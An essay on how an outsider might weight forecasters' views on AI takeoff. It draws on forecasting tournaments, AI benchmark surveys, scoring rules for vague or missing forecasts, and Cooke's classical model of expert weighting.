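Elections, border disputes and AI benchmark results come round every year, and anyone can score forecasts of them. An outsider could rate people on questions like these and assume that some of the skill they show carries over to takeoff. How much carries over depends on the correlation between the two skills, a number from −1 to 1 that is high when the people who are good at one are mostly the people who are good at the other. If both skills follow something like a bell curve, the best guess is

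expected skill on takeoff = correlation × score on the nearby questions,

where both quantities are in standard deviations from the average forecaster. Someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of the field. If such a forecaster's skill carries over with a correlation of 0.5, we should expect her to be half a standard deviation above average on takeoff. If the correlation is 0.1, we should expect a tenth.

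An outsider can turn this into a deference weight by estimating how likely she is to be better at takeoff than an average forecaster. That probability is about 66% if the correlation is 0.5 and 53% if it is 0.1. They might then give her that share of the weight and the average forecaster the rest. If she gives fast takeoff one chance in three and the average forecaster gives it 95%, equal weights produce 64%, as before. A correlation of 0.5 lowers this to 54%, and a correlation of 0.1 lowers it only to 62%. The method therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation, which nobody has measured for takeoff.

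The Good Judgment Project provides a benchmark for how well forecasting skill carries over. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of its volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events, generally between a month and a year ahead. The project called the top 2% each year superforecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. Both figures are for the same people answering the same sort of question. A correlation of 0.5 between accuracy on such questions and accuracy on takeoff would mean that skill at forecasting elections a year ahead carries over to forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI almost as well as it carries over to the next year's elections.

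Kokotajlo thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills, because people who were accurate on some geopolitical questions tended to be accurate on others. But he warns that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to connect short-run accuracy with views about the distant future. From June to October 2022, 169 people (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting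 tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Four of the outcomes concerned AI: scores on three language-model benchmarks and a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Christiano's 8% in his bet was close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% was higher than either group's.

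Applying Christiano's rule for the bet to the two groups, starting from equal weights, would give the experts 79% of the weight after the Olympiad result and 98% after all four. The 98% is far too high because the four outcomes aren't independent. They all reflect the same surprise, how quickly language models improved, and whether an expert saw that coming would have determined how well they did on every question.

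On the full set of questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Overall, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

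An outsider will therefore favour the experts if they think only AI questions are close enough to takeoff, and no group if they want a larger sample. The AI questions do seem more relevant, but four results that rose together are weak evidence for ranking the groups. The tournament provides better evidence for combining forecasts than for choosing a group. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, several times what anyone could have gained by picking the right group. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

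The organisers hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to believe, so they sorted participants by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero.

The tournament result doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions. The transfer rule requires the correlation between accuracy on one set of questions and accuracy on another. The tournament measured the correlation between short-run accuracy and belief about long-run risk, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. Suppose the best estimate of some risk, given everything people could know today, is 5%. Three good short-run forecasters say 4%, 5% and 6%, and three poor ones say 1%, 5% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy and belief are uncorrelated, even though the good forecasters are much closer to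 the best estimate on average. The correlation would also be near zero if skill didn't carry over at all and everyone was guessing. The outsider does learn that the accurate forecasters don't lean to one side, so she can't pick a side by following them.

Waiting for the outcome of a single event wouldn't help much in judging forecasters. Once a yes-or-no question resolves, the Brier score ranks people by how close their probability was to the outcome, so someone who recklessly said 0% or 100% may come first. To find out whether forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions, researchers need many such questions whose answers are already known.

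### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Philip Tetlock, who helped run the Good Judgment Project, asked a few dozen people in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

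Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than everyone else on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Everyone's forecasts were less accurate at longer ranges, but the error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues summarise this as accuracy falling faster on topics where expertise gave no edge in shorter-range forecasts.

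This mildly supports the transfer method. Long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and an advantage at five years may indicate an advantage at twenty-five, at least within one subject. But the comparison covers only two subjects and very few people. The 1988 round had 13 forecasters, four of whom counted as proliferation specialists. The forecasters also worked quickly, using a scale so coarse that 65% of their answers were zero.

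The resemblance to takeoff is also weak. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success, but believers in fast takeoff don't expect AI to behave that way. The researchers also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Takeoff is more like a nuclear war than like another country getting the bomb, so a forecaster who has built up a real advantage over dozens of ordinary questions could still lose it on the one that matters most.

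### A year of AI forecasts

Anyone who thinks geopolitics is too far from takeoff can use questions about AI instead. AI Digest asked people to predict AI benchmark scores, company revenue and some other effects of AI by the end of 2025. It got 421 forecasters, many early in their careers and most expecting AI to advance quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the results. OpenAI released its o3 model while people were still answering, so three of the starting figures in the table have a second number, the best score after o3.

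| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
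| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and badly on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the error. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion, but even someone who started there and assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench but only 58% for revenue.

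The revenue question is the closest in the table to Christiano's test, which measures takeoff by economic output. The same crowd that could predict how well AI systems would do on research tasks was off by nearly a factor of two when forecasting AI companies' revenue only a year ahead. If skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over so poorly to those companies' revenue, it would be optimistic to expect it to carry over well to the growth of the world economy during takeoff.

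The survey also compared people who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 (short timelines) with people who expected this later (long timelines). On the benchmarks, the long-timeline group had a mean score of 0.059 and the short-timeline group −0.014. Individual scores ran from around −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. This evidence is too weak to justify favouring either group.

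Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines, meaning they expect AI to take a long time to reach human level, without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may just think that benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. This is how Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differs from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Two such people could give identical forecasts for every benchmark and get identical scores, which would not show who was right about when AI will reach human level. The same difficulty applies to predictions about takeoff, which concern how abruptly AI will pass that level.

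The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421. If the scores had followed a bell curve, that would be roughly 2.4 standard deviations above average. The transfer rule would then put her 1.2 standard deviations above average on takeoff with a correlation of 0.5, or 0.24 with a correlation of 0.1. An advantage of 1.2 would justify giving her substantially more weight than other forecasters, while 0.24 would barely matter. Both figures are probably too high, because a few people did terribly and skewed the scores, and because people near the top of a one-year ranking have usually had some luck.

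### Letting a panel decide what happened

Some forecasts are hard to score because people will disagree about whether the event occurred. One example is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, deals with this by letting its own members decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen.

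It gave the panel a definition to vote on. To qualify, a system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, most likely around 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a cruder version of this method, forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

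A panel could also vote on takeoff, deciding each year whether AI had passed human level and, if so, whether it had done so abruptly. This would give a verdict even if people disagreed about economic statistics, and theorists could start forecasting the vote now. But although a vote would make a vague question scorable, it wouldn't make the answer come any sooner. If takeoff takes a few weeks, as Yudkowsky once thought likely, there may be no time to hold a vote and not much point in adjusting anyone's weight afterwards. Theorists would also be forecasting what the panelists will say, which may differ from what is true.

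The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario is easy to confuse with the probability of that scenario. An earlier wave of the survey asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world was closest to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the organisers at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after readers objected that someone could be certain both that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and that the majority would choose another.

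The panel also answers questions that resolve soon, which will eventually give its members a track record. One of these questions shows how quickly AI forecasts can go out of date. In the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was then an hour and a half, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

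People with good general forecasting records have underestimated the speed of AI progress several times, so an outsider could reasonably shift all their AI forecasts towards faster progress. She can do this without choosing between theorists, and it doesn't favour fast takeoff, since progress can be faster than expected and still smooth.

### AI forecasters

By the summer of 2026, some of the best available forecasters were AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. One of them, built by Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical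 extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

Scott Alexander gives rough scores for AI and human forecasters in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* On his scale, an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at 30, professional superforecasters at 35, and the best human team at 40 to 50.

These systems have advantages as candidates for deference. They will answer almost any question, including the ones about takeoff that human theorists avoid. They can also answer hundreds of related questions in a few weeks, so luck affects their scores much less than it affects the score of someone with one settled bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander recounts asking one of them whether the number of colds in the US would halve by 2040, which took five minutes and cost him $8.

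But more scores on nearby questions only make the second number in the transfer rule more precise. The correlation is at least as uncertain for an AI system as for a person, because people have a history of skill in one field going along with skill in another. Alexander thinks it would be foolish to doubt these systems on elections and wars within the next year, but says there is less evidence about how they handle long-term, society-wide and truly weird events. Takeoff fits all three descriptions. He asked two of the systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which people in his movement are working hard to bring about, and they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it challenged his worldview.

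He may well be right about the range, but an outsider who makes that exception whenever she dislikes the answer isn't deferring to anyone. She should decide how much weight an AI forecaster deserves on takeoff before she asks it. The system Alexander consulted about colds cited 212 sources, and one researching takeoff would presumably find the essays of Yudkowsky and Christiano. Its forecast would then be partly a judgement on their dispute, so she shouldn't treat it as an independent opinion.

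Even if all their skill carried over to takeoff, much better forecasters would leave an undecided outsider still fairly undecided. Alexander guessed in several ways how good AI forecasters could eventually become and got scores between 56 and 85. If a prediction market stood at 50% on something that will in fact happen, forecasters with those scores would say between 54% and 62% on average. These figures come from mostly geopolitical questions, though, and Alexander suspects that some questions about AI are different. Someone who really understood AI and economics might be able to say with near-certainty whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Takeoff could be like that, but a score on geopolitical questions doesn't measure the understanding of AI needed to get it right.

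### Whether success with narrow AI counts

Rob Bensinger, who had defended Yudkowsky in the argument over track records, raised this problem against the method as a whole. Benchmarks and Olympiads concern narrow AI, systems that do particular tasks. As Bensinger explains Yudkowsky's view, AI is a series of separate developments, and AGI will be another with no necessary connection to the earlier ones. Correctly predicting four developments in narrow AI would then be weak evidence that someone can predict a fifth of a very different kind, and even weaker evidence that they can predict AGI.

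Bensinger's own argument for a fast takeoff is that an invention starts working at a particular time and can be very powerful when it does. The first aeroplanes, for example, could already carry more than any bird. This argument has little to do with trends, so a person could be right about it and still be mediocre at predicting next year's benchmarks.

Christiano answered that Yudkowsky himself had made narrow AI relevant by writing that the sort of person who believed Hanson's arguments in 2008 was later caught off guard by AlphaGo and GPT-3, an early large language model. Christiano said that Yudkowsky was mediocre at prediction and overconfident, though he didn't claim to be exceptional at it himself. He argued that anyone who says a way of forecasting doesn't work should say what works better and be willing to make forecasts that allow a comparison.

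This seems right as a reply to Yudkowsky's boasting. If surprises in narrow AI count against gradualists, successful forecasts of narrow AI must count in their favour. But the argument doesn't show that such forecasts are much evidence about AGI. Bensinger could accept all of it by agreeing that nobody should gain or lose credit for them, though Yudkowsky would then have to give up the credit for his Olympiad bet too.

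Bensinger also suggested testing the two pictures of AI by asking people to predict how well AI will do on fifty tasks over the next five years. Yudkowsky should expect everyone to predict fairly badly, and should expect more sudden jumps than Christiano does. The AI Digest survey is a small version of this test, and its results were mixed. The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five benchmarks and missed by 20 percentage points on another. FrontierMath was one of the two that forecasters got nearly right, but its best score had jumped from 2% to about 24% with o3 within a month of the benchmark's release. The forecasters who answered before that jump had guessed much too low.

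Bensinger's estimate that benchmark forecasts supply only 1% to 10% of the relevant evidence implies, on a loose reading, a correlation between the two skills of 0.1 to about 0.3, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation the skills have in common. With a correlation of 0.3, the forecaster in the opening example, who was one standard deviation above average, would get 59% of the weight, and the outsider's probability of fast takeoff would fall from 64% to 59%. A more optimistic correlation of 0.5 would lower that probability to 54%. Rethink Priorities has called for research on how well short-term skill predicts long-term skill, but the correlation would have to be surprisingly high to make much difference here.

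The problem comes from Nguyen's second condition for a cognitive island, the lack of a link to a field that outsiders can test. Where there is a link, as between particle physics and nuclear engineering, Nguyen says outsiders can use what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. If the physics were badly wrong, some of the reactors would presumably fail. But someone who forecasts benchmarks by extending a line on a graph isn't using a theory of takeoff, so the forecast would be the same whether the theory was right or wrong. The only link between the two fields is then the forecaster's general good judgement, which deserves some weight but isn't evidence for the theory.

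A better link would be a nearby question where a forecaster's answer depends on his theory of takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions about AI risk by asking 22 people who disagreed about it to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. Similar questions about takeoff could come from Christiano's expectation that investors will crowd into every valuable use of AI, leaving little room for sudden jumps in profit. He would have to say how large a jump would count against his theory, and Yudkowsky would have to say how likely he thinks such a jump is. If either leaves the answer open, a good score on the question can't support his theory.

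## Charging for imprecision

A vague forecast can even earn a theorist a good score. Suppose he says that an AI company's profits "could well" jump next year. One reader might take this to mean a 30% chance and another an 80% chance. If nobody fixes the meaning beforehand, the theorist can choose it once he knows the result. When profits jump, he says he meant 80%, and his Brier score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. When they don't, he says he meant 30% and scores 0.09. Both scores look excellent next to the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%.

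In effect he has given a jump in profits an 80% chance and no jump a 70% chance, which adds up to 150%. Christiano's rule for the Olympiad bet multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, so it would reward him either way. If he started with the same weight as a rival who gave a jump a 55% chance, he would have 59% of the weight if profits jumped and 61% if they didn't. After five such predictions he would have between 87% and 90%.

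The outsider can stop this by averaging his score over the whole range. If every probability in the range is an equally good reading, then

average Brier score = (outcome − midpoint)² + width² / 12,

where the last term is the variance of a number spread evenly over the range. Here the midpoint is 0.55 and the width is 0.5. The theorist scores 0.2025 + 0.0208 = 0.223 if profits jump and 0.3025 + 0.0208 = 0.323 if they don't. Most of the difference comes from taking away his choice of reading. The width penalty itself is small, and even a range from 0% to 100% adds only 0.083.

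*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) scores a vague forecast at its midpoint, without a width penalty, on the grounds that a probability equally likely to lie anywhere in a range has the midpoint as its expected value. Midpoint scoring already penalizes a theorist who knows more than he says. If he has good reason to believe 80%, he can expect a score of 0.16 from saying so and a worse score, 0.22, from saying "could well". But a theorist whose real view is 55%, the midpoint of "could well", gets the same score whether he gives the number or the phrase. The width penalty gives him a worse score for the phrase too, because some listeners will act on a probability he never meant.

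### Who fixes the range

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, so the Chiefs score 0.09 if "fair" is read as the general's 30%, but 0.36 if Kennedy took it to mean 60%.

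The cleanest solution is for speakers to set the range themselves in advance. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe a procedure in which participants gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for each event. The researchers mostly scored the best estimates. They asked for the bounds mainly to make participants think harder and to show how sure each one was. Penalizing wide ranges would spoil that second purpose, because participants could improve their scores by reporting narrow ranges even when they felt unsure.

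A shared dictionary of probability terms also works if people agree to it beforehand. US intelligence guidelines, for example, define "even chance" as 45% to 55%. But takeoff theorists wrote most of their statements years ago without such a dictionary, so somebody else has to interpret them. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* scores published forecasts by the probabilities that their wording suggests. For takeoff, the interpreters should include readers from both camps, and ideally they should not see the author's name or the outcome. Otherwise, an admirer of Yudkowsky and a critic will tend to infer different probabilities from the same sentence.

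If Yudkowsky's "likely" in the debate with Hanson covers 55% to 95%, the midpoint is 75% and the width penalty is 0.013. He would score 0.08 if AI raced ahead in weeks or hours and 0.58 if it didn't. Because he gave no date, nobody can assign either score until takeoff is over.

Vagueness about the event can worsen a theorist's score more than vagueness about its probability. Suppose he gives an 80% chance that AI will "transform" some industry, and it does so under half of the reasonable definitions. His Brier score is 0.04 under those definitions and 0.64 under the others. If he may pick the definition, he gets 0.04. If we average over the definitions, he gets 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

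### Scoring silence

Abstaining from a question that others answered is the extreme case of imprecision. Whatever a refusal reveals about a theorist, anyone comparing scores has to assign one to the missing forecast.

One option is to treat silence as a forecast of 50%, which always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, a silent theorist would then have beaten both Yudkowsky, who scored 0.71, and Christiano, who scored 0.85. But on a list of unlikely events that didn't happen, the silent theorist would do far worse than anyone who said 5%, which would score 0.0025. The silent theorist's rank would depend mostly on how many surprises the list contained.

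Another option is to give the silent theorist the median of his peers' forecasts. On the Olympiad that would have been 12%, for a score of 0.77, which seems fair. In a larger group it would be too generous. In the 2022 risk tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, so under this rule people could have beaten most of their rivals by not answering. Giving him the average score of those who answered would remove this advantage.

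The outsider can also leave the question out of the theorist's score. This is harmless if theorists skip questions at random, but people skip the ones they find hard. Someone who answers only three easy questions out of twenty, saying 95% and being right each time, scores 0.0025. A colleague who answers all twenty might score 0.15, which is worse, and still be the better forecaster.

The least bad choice is probably to compare two theorists only on questions both answered, and to keep their weights close to equal when there are few such questions. For Yudkowsky and Christiano, that leaves the Olympiad bet. Under this rule, a theorist doesn't lose weight by not answering a question, but doesn't gain any either.

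### What coarse forecasts lose

A theorist might reply that he is vague because his subject doesn't support exact numbers. Foreign-policy analysts often say the same about theirs, and Friedman and colleagues tested the claim on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories and rounded each forecast to the middle of its category. Three categories correspond roughly to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Two categories correspond to phrases like "we believe", which tell the reader little more than that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much this rounding worsened the average Brier score.

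| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are very large partly because their original scores were so good. If a forecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, she scores 0.0004. With two categories, her 2% becomes 25% and her score becomes 0.0625, about 150 times worse, although both forecasts rated the event unlikely. Their median losses were smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142%.

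This doesn't mean everyone should quote probabilities to the nearest percent. People other than superforecasters showed no significant loss of accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks the loss was probably real but too small to detect. For the most extreme forecasts, rounding into seven categories slightly improved the median score, which suggests that some people who said 1% or 99% were overconfident. An outsider might keep this in mind when a takeoff theorist is nearly certain.

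The forecasts came on average 76 days before their questions closed. Nobody has repeated the test on questions decades away, where people may be able to distinguish only a few levels of probability. The participants had all given numbers, so the study measures what listeners lose when someone makes an existing number less precise. It doesn't show that a theorist who has never thought in probabilities would produce good ones if pressed. But saying "likely" is close to using the two-category scale, on which even untrained people working alone lost 15% of their accuracy.

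### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method that weights experts by both their accuracy and their precision. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, where officials had to act before anyone could check the experts' answers. Outsiders to the debate over AI takeoff also have to act before they can check the experts' answers.

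The experts first answer test questions from their field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes one such question, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

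The calibration score measures how well the expert's bins match those percentages. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, starts from

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. D is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck, which comes from a standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that the expert's stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

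The information score measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible answers. It doesn't depend on the true answers, so experts can raise it just by narrowing their ranges. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the range between the low and high numbers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

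Three imaginary experts answer ten questions, giving a range for each. The careful expert's ranges contain eight of the ten answers. The overconfident expert's ranges are about a quarter as wide and contain only three. The vague expert's ranges are about four times as wide as the careful expert's and contain all ten. The information scores in the table are assumed values chosen to match these widths.

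| Expert | Answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 86% |
| Overconfident | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| Vague | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 14% |

For the careful expert, D is 2 × (1 ln 2 + 4 ln 0.89 + 4 ln 0.89 + 1 ln 2), or 0.89, which is unremarkable. For the overconfident expert it is 21.1, which a well-calibrated expert would reach about once in 10,000 tries. To offset that with narrow ranges, the overconfident expert would need an information score more than 8,000 times the careful expert's. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove the overconfident expert.

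The vague expert's calibration score drops only a little, because ten questions are too few to show that the ranges are too wide. With fifty questions in the same proportions, the score would fall from 0.55 to about 0.01. On a short test, nearly all of the penalty for imprecision therefore comes from the information score.

The model penalizes overconfidence far more than vagueness, and overconfidence is very common. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of 530 experts in real studies had calibration scores below 0.05 when answering questions from their own fields.

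### Whether the weights hold up

Weights that fit the test questions may fail on other questions, and the questions people care about usually have no known answers. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen checked for this problem by removing one test question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. The performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

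In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) answered that removing questions one at a time is biased against his method. Suppose two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads, and the tosses so far include as many heads as tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who said 80% gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, though the removed toss it is used to predict was a tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. Cooke instead split the questions in half and used the weights from each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

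Later tests set the weights using 80% of the questions and checked them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. The count has since risen to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about one in five million.

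But a win here means a higher product of calibration and information, the same product that sets the weights. Performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower, although their calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse than that of equal weights, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Someone who mainly wants a best guess gains less from them. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle numbers gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their whole ranges with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining those ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them, and performance weights reduced the error by only a further 12% or so.

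The weights for particular people are also unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets scored 20 experts on 16 test questions. When the analysts recalculated the weights from every set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight got no weight from some sets and all of it from others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate the method but not any specific set of weights. They also shuffled answers among the experts in each panel to see whether the differences between people could be noise. Noise couldn't explain the differences in most panels, but perhaps one panel in five had no real differences.

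Clemen also asked whether the scheme encourages honesty on every question. The vague expert in the table could raise their calibration score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately giving one absurd range that misses the true value. Cooke replies that experts do best in the long run by reporting what they believe, and that he wants the scheme to produce good combined forecasts rather than reward each answer.

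Cooke illustrates the difference with two imaginary weather forecasters who each make 1,000 predictions. For one, it rains on 55% of the days with a 55% forecast, 65% of the days with a 65% forecast, and so on. For the other, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. The well-calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.17 and the badly calibrated one gets 0.08, where lower is better. Cooke takes this as a reason not to use such scores for his purpose, but an outsider deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the badly calibrated forecaster.

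### Applying the model to takeoff theorists

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano would each have to give low, middle and high numbers for the same ten or more questions. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined used between 7 and 17. The questions could cover next year's revenue at the largest AI companies, the cost of the biggest training run, METR's time horizon and growth in labour productivity. The theorists would also have to state their views on takeoff as a quantity, such as the number of months between AI matching the best human researchers and AI making them irrelevant. The outsider could then combine those ranges using the weights from the test.

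In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding even in ordinary use. Finding good test questions takes thorough knowledge of the subject, and in the ice sheet study the team spent more time agreeing on the questions than producing them. Takeoff theorists would have a reason to argue over every question. One who extrapolates trends would do well on a list of mostly trend questions, and his opponents would say the list had assumed his conclusion.

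Questions about AI also tend to have related answers, but the calibration score treats each as a separate trial. Suppose language models improve faster than a theorist expected, and all ten answers are above his high numbers. His calibration score would be less than one in a trillion. He may have made only one mistake, but the formula counts it ten times. To avoid this, the outsider would need questions from unrelated parts of the subject, and there may not be ten such parts.

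When a theorist skips questions, Cooke's software scores all the experts as if they had answered only as many questions as the one who answered fewest. That is tolerable when someone skips one question in ten, but if Yudkowsky answered only two, the test could hardly distinguish between the experts.

Even if all this worked, the result might be hard to use. In 12 of the 33 studies, optimisation gave all the weight to a single expert. An outsider could end up deferring completely to one of three theorists because of ten questions about the next year or two, when a different ten might have picked someone else. She would also be assuming that skill at the test questions carries over to takeoff, and nobody has measured that correlation. It would be more sensible to use the test to spot severe overconfidence, and to give fairly similar weights to those who pass.

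### Forecasters who were specific

Some people who write about the future of AI have made predictions specific enough to check in detail. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of where he thought AI was heading. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades the predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader gave each one 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means people already knew it and 5 means there was no trend to base it on.

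Of 35 predictions, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, but a commenter noticed that the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Accuracy fell as the predictions looked further ahead, from 7 out of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader reported an average correctness of 1.43, though the yearly figures imply 1.34. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average.

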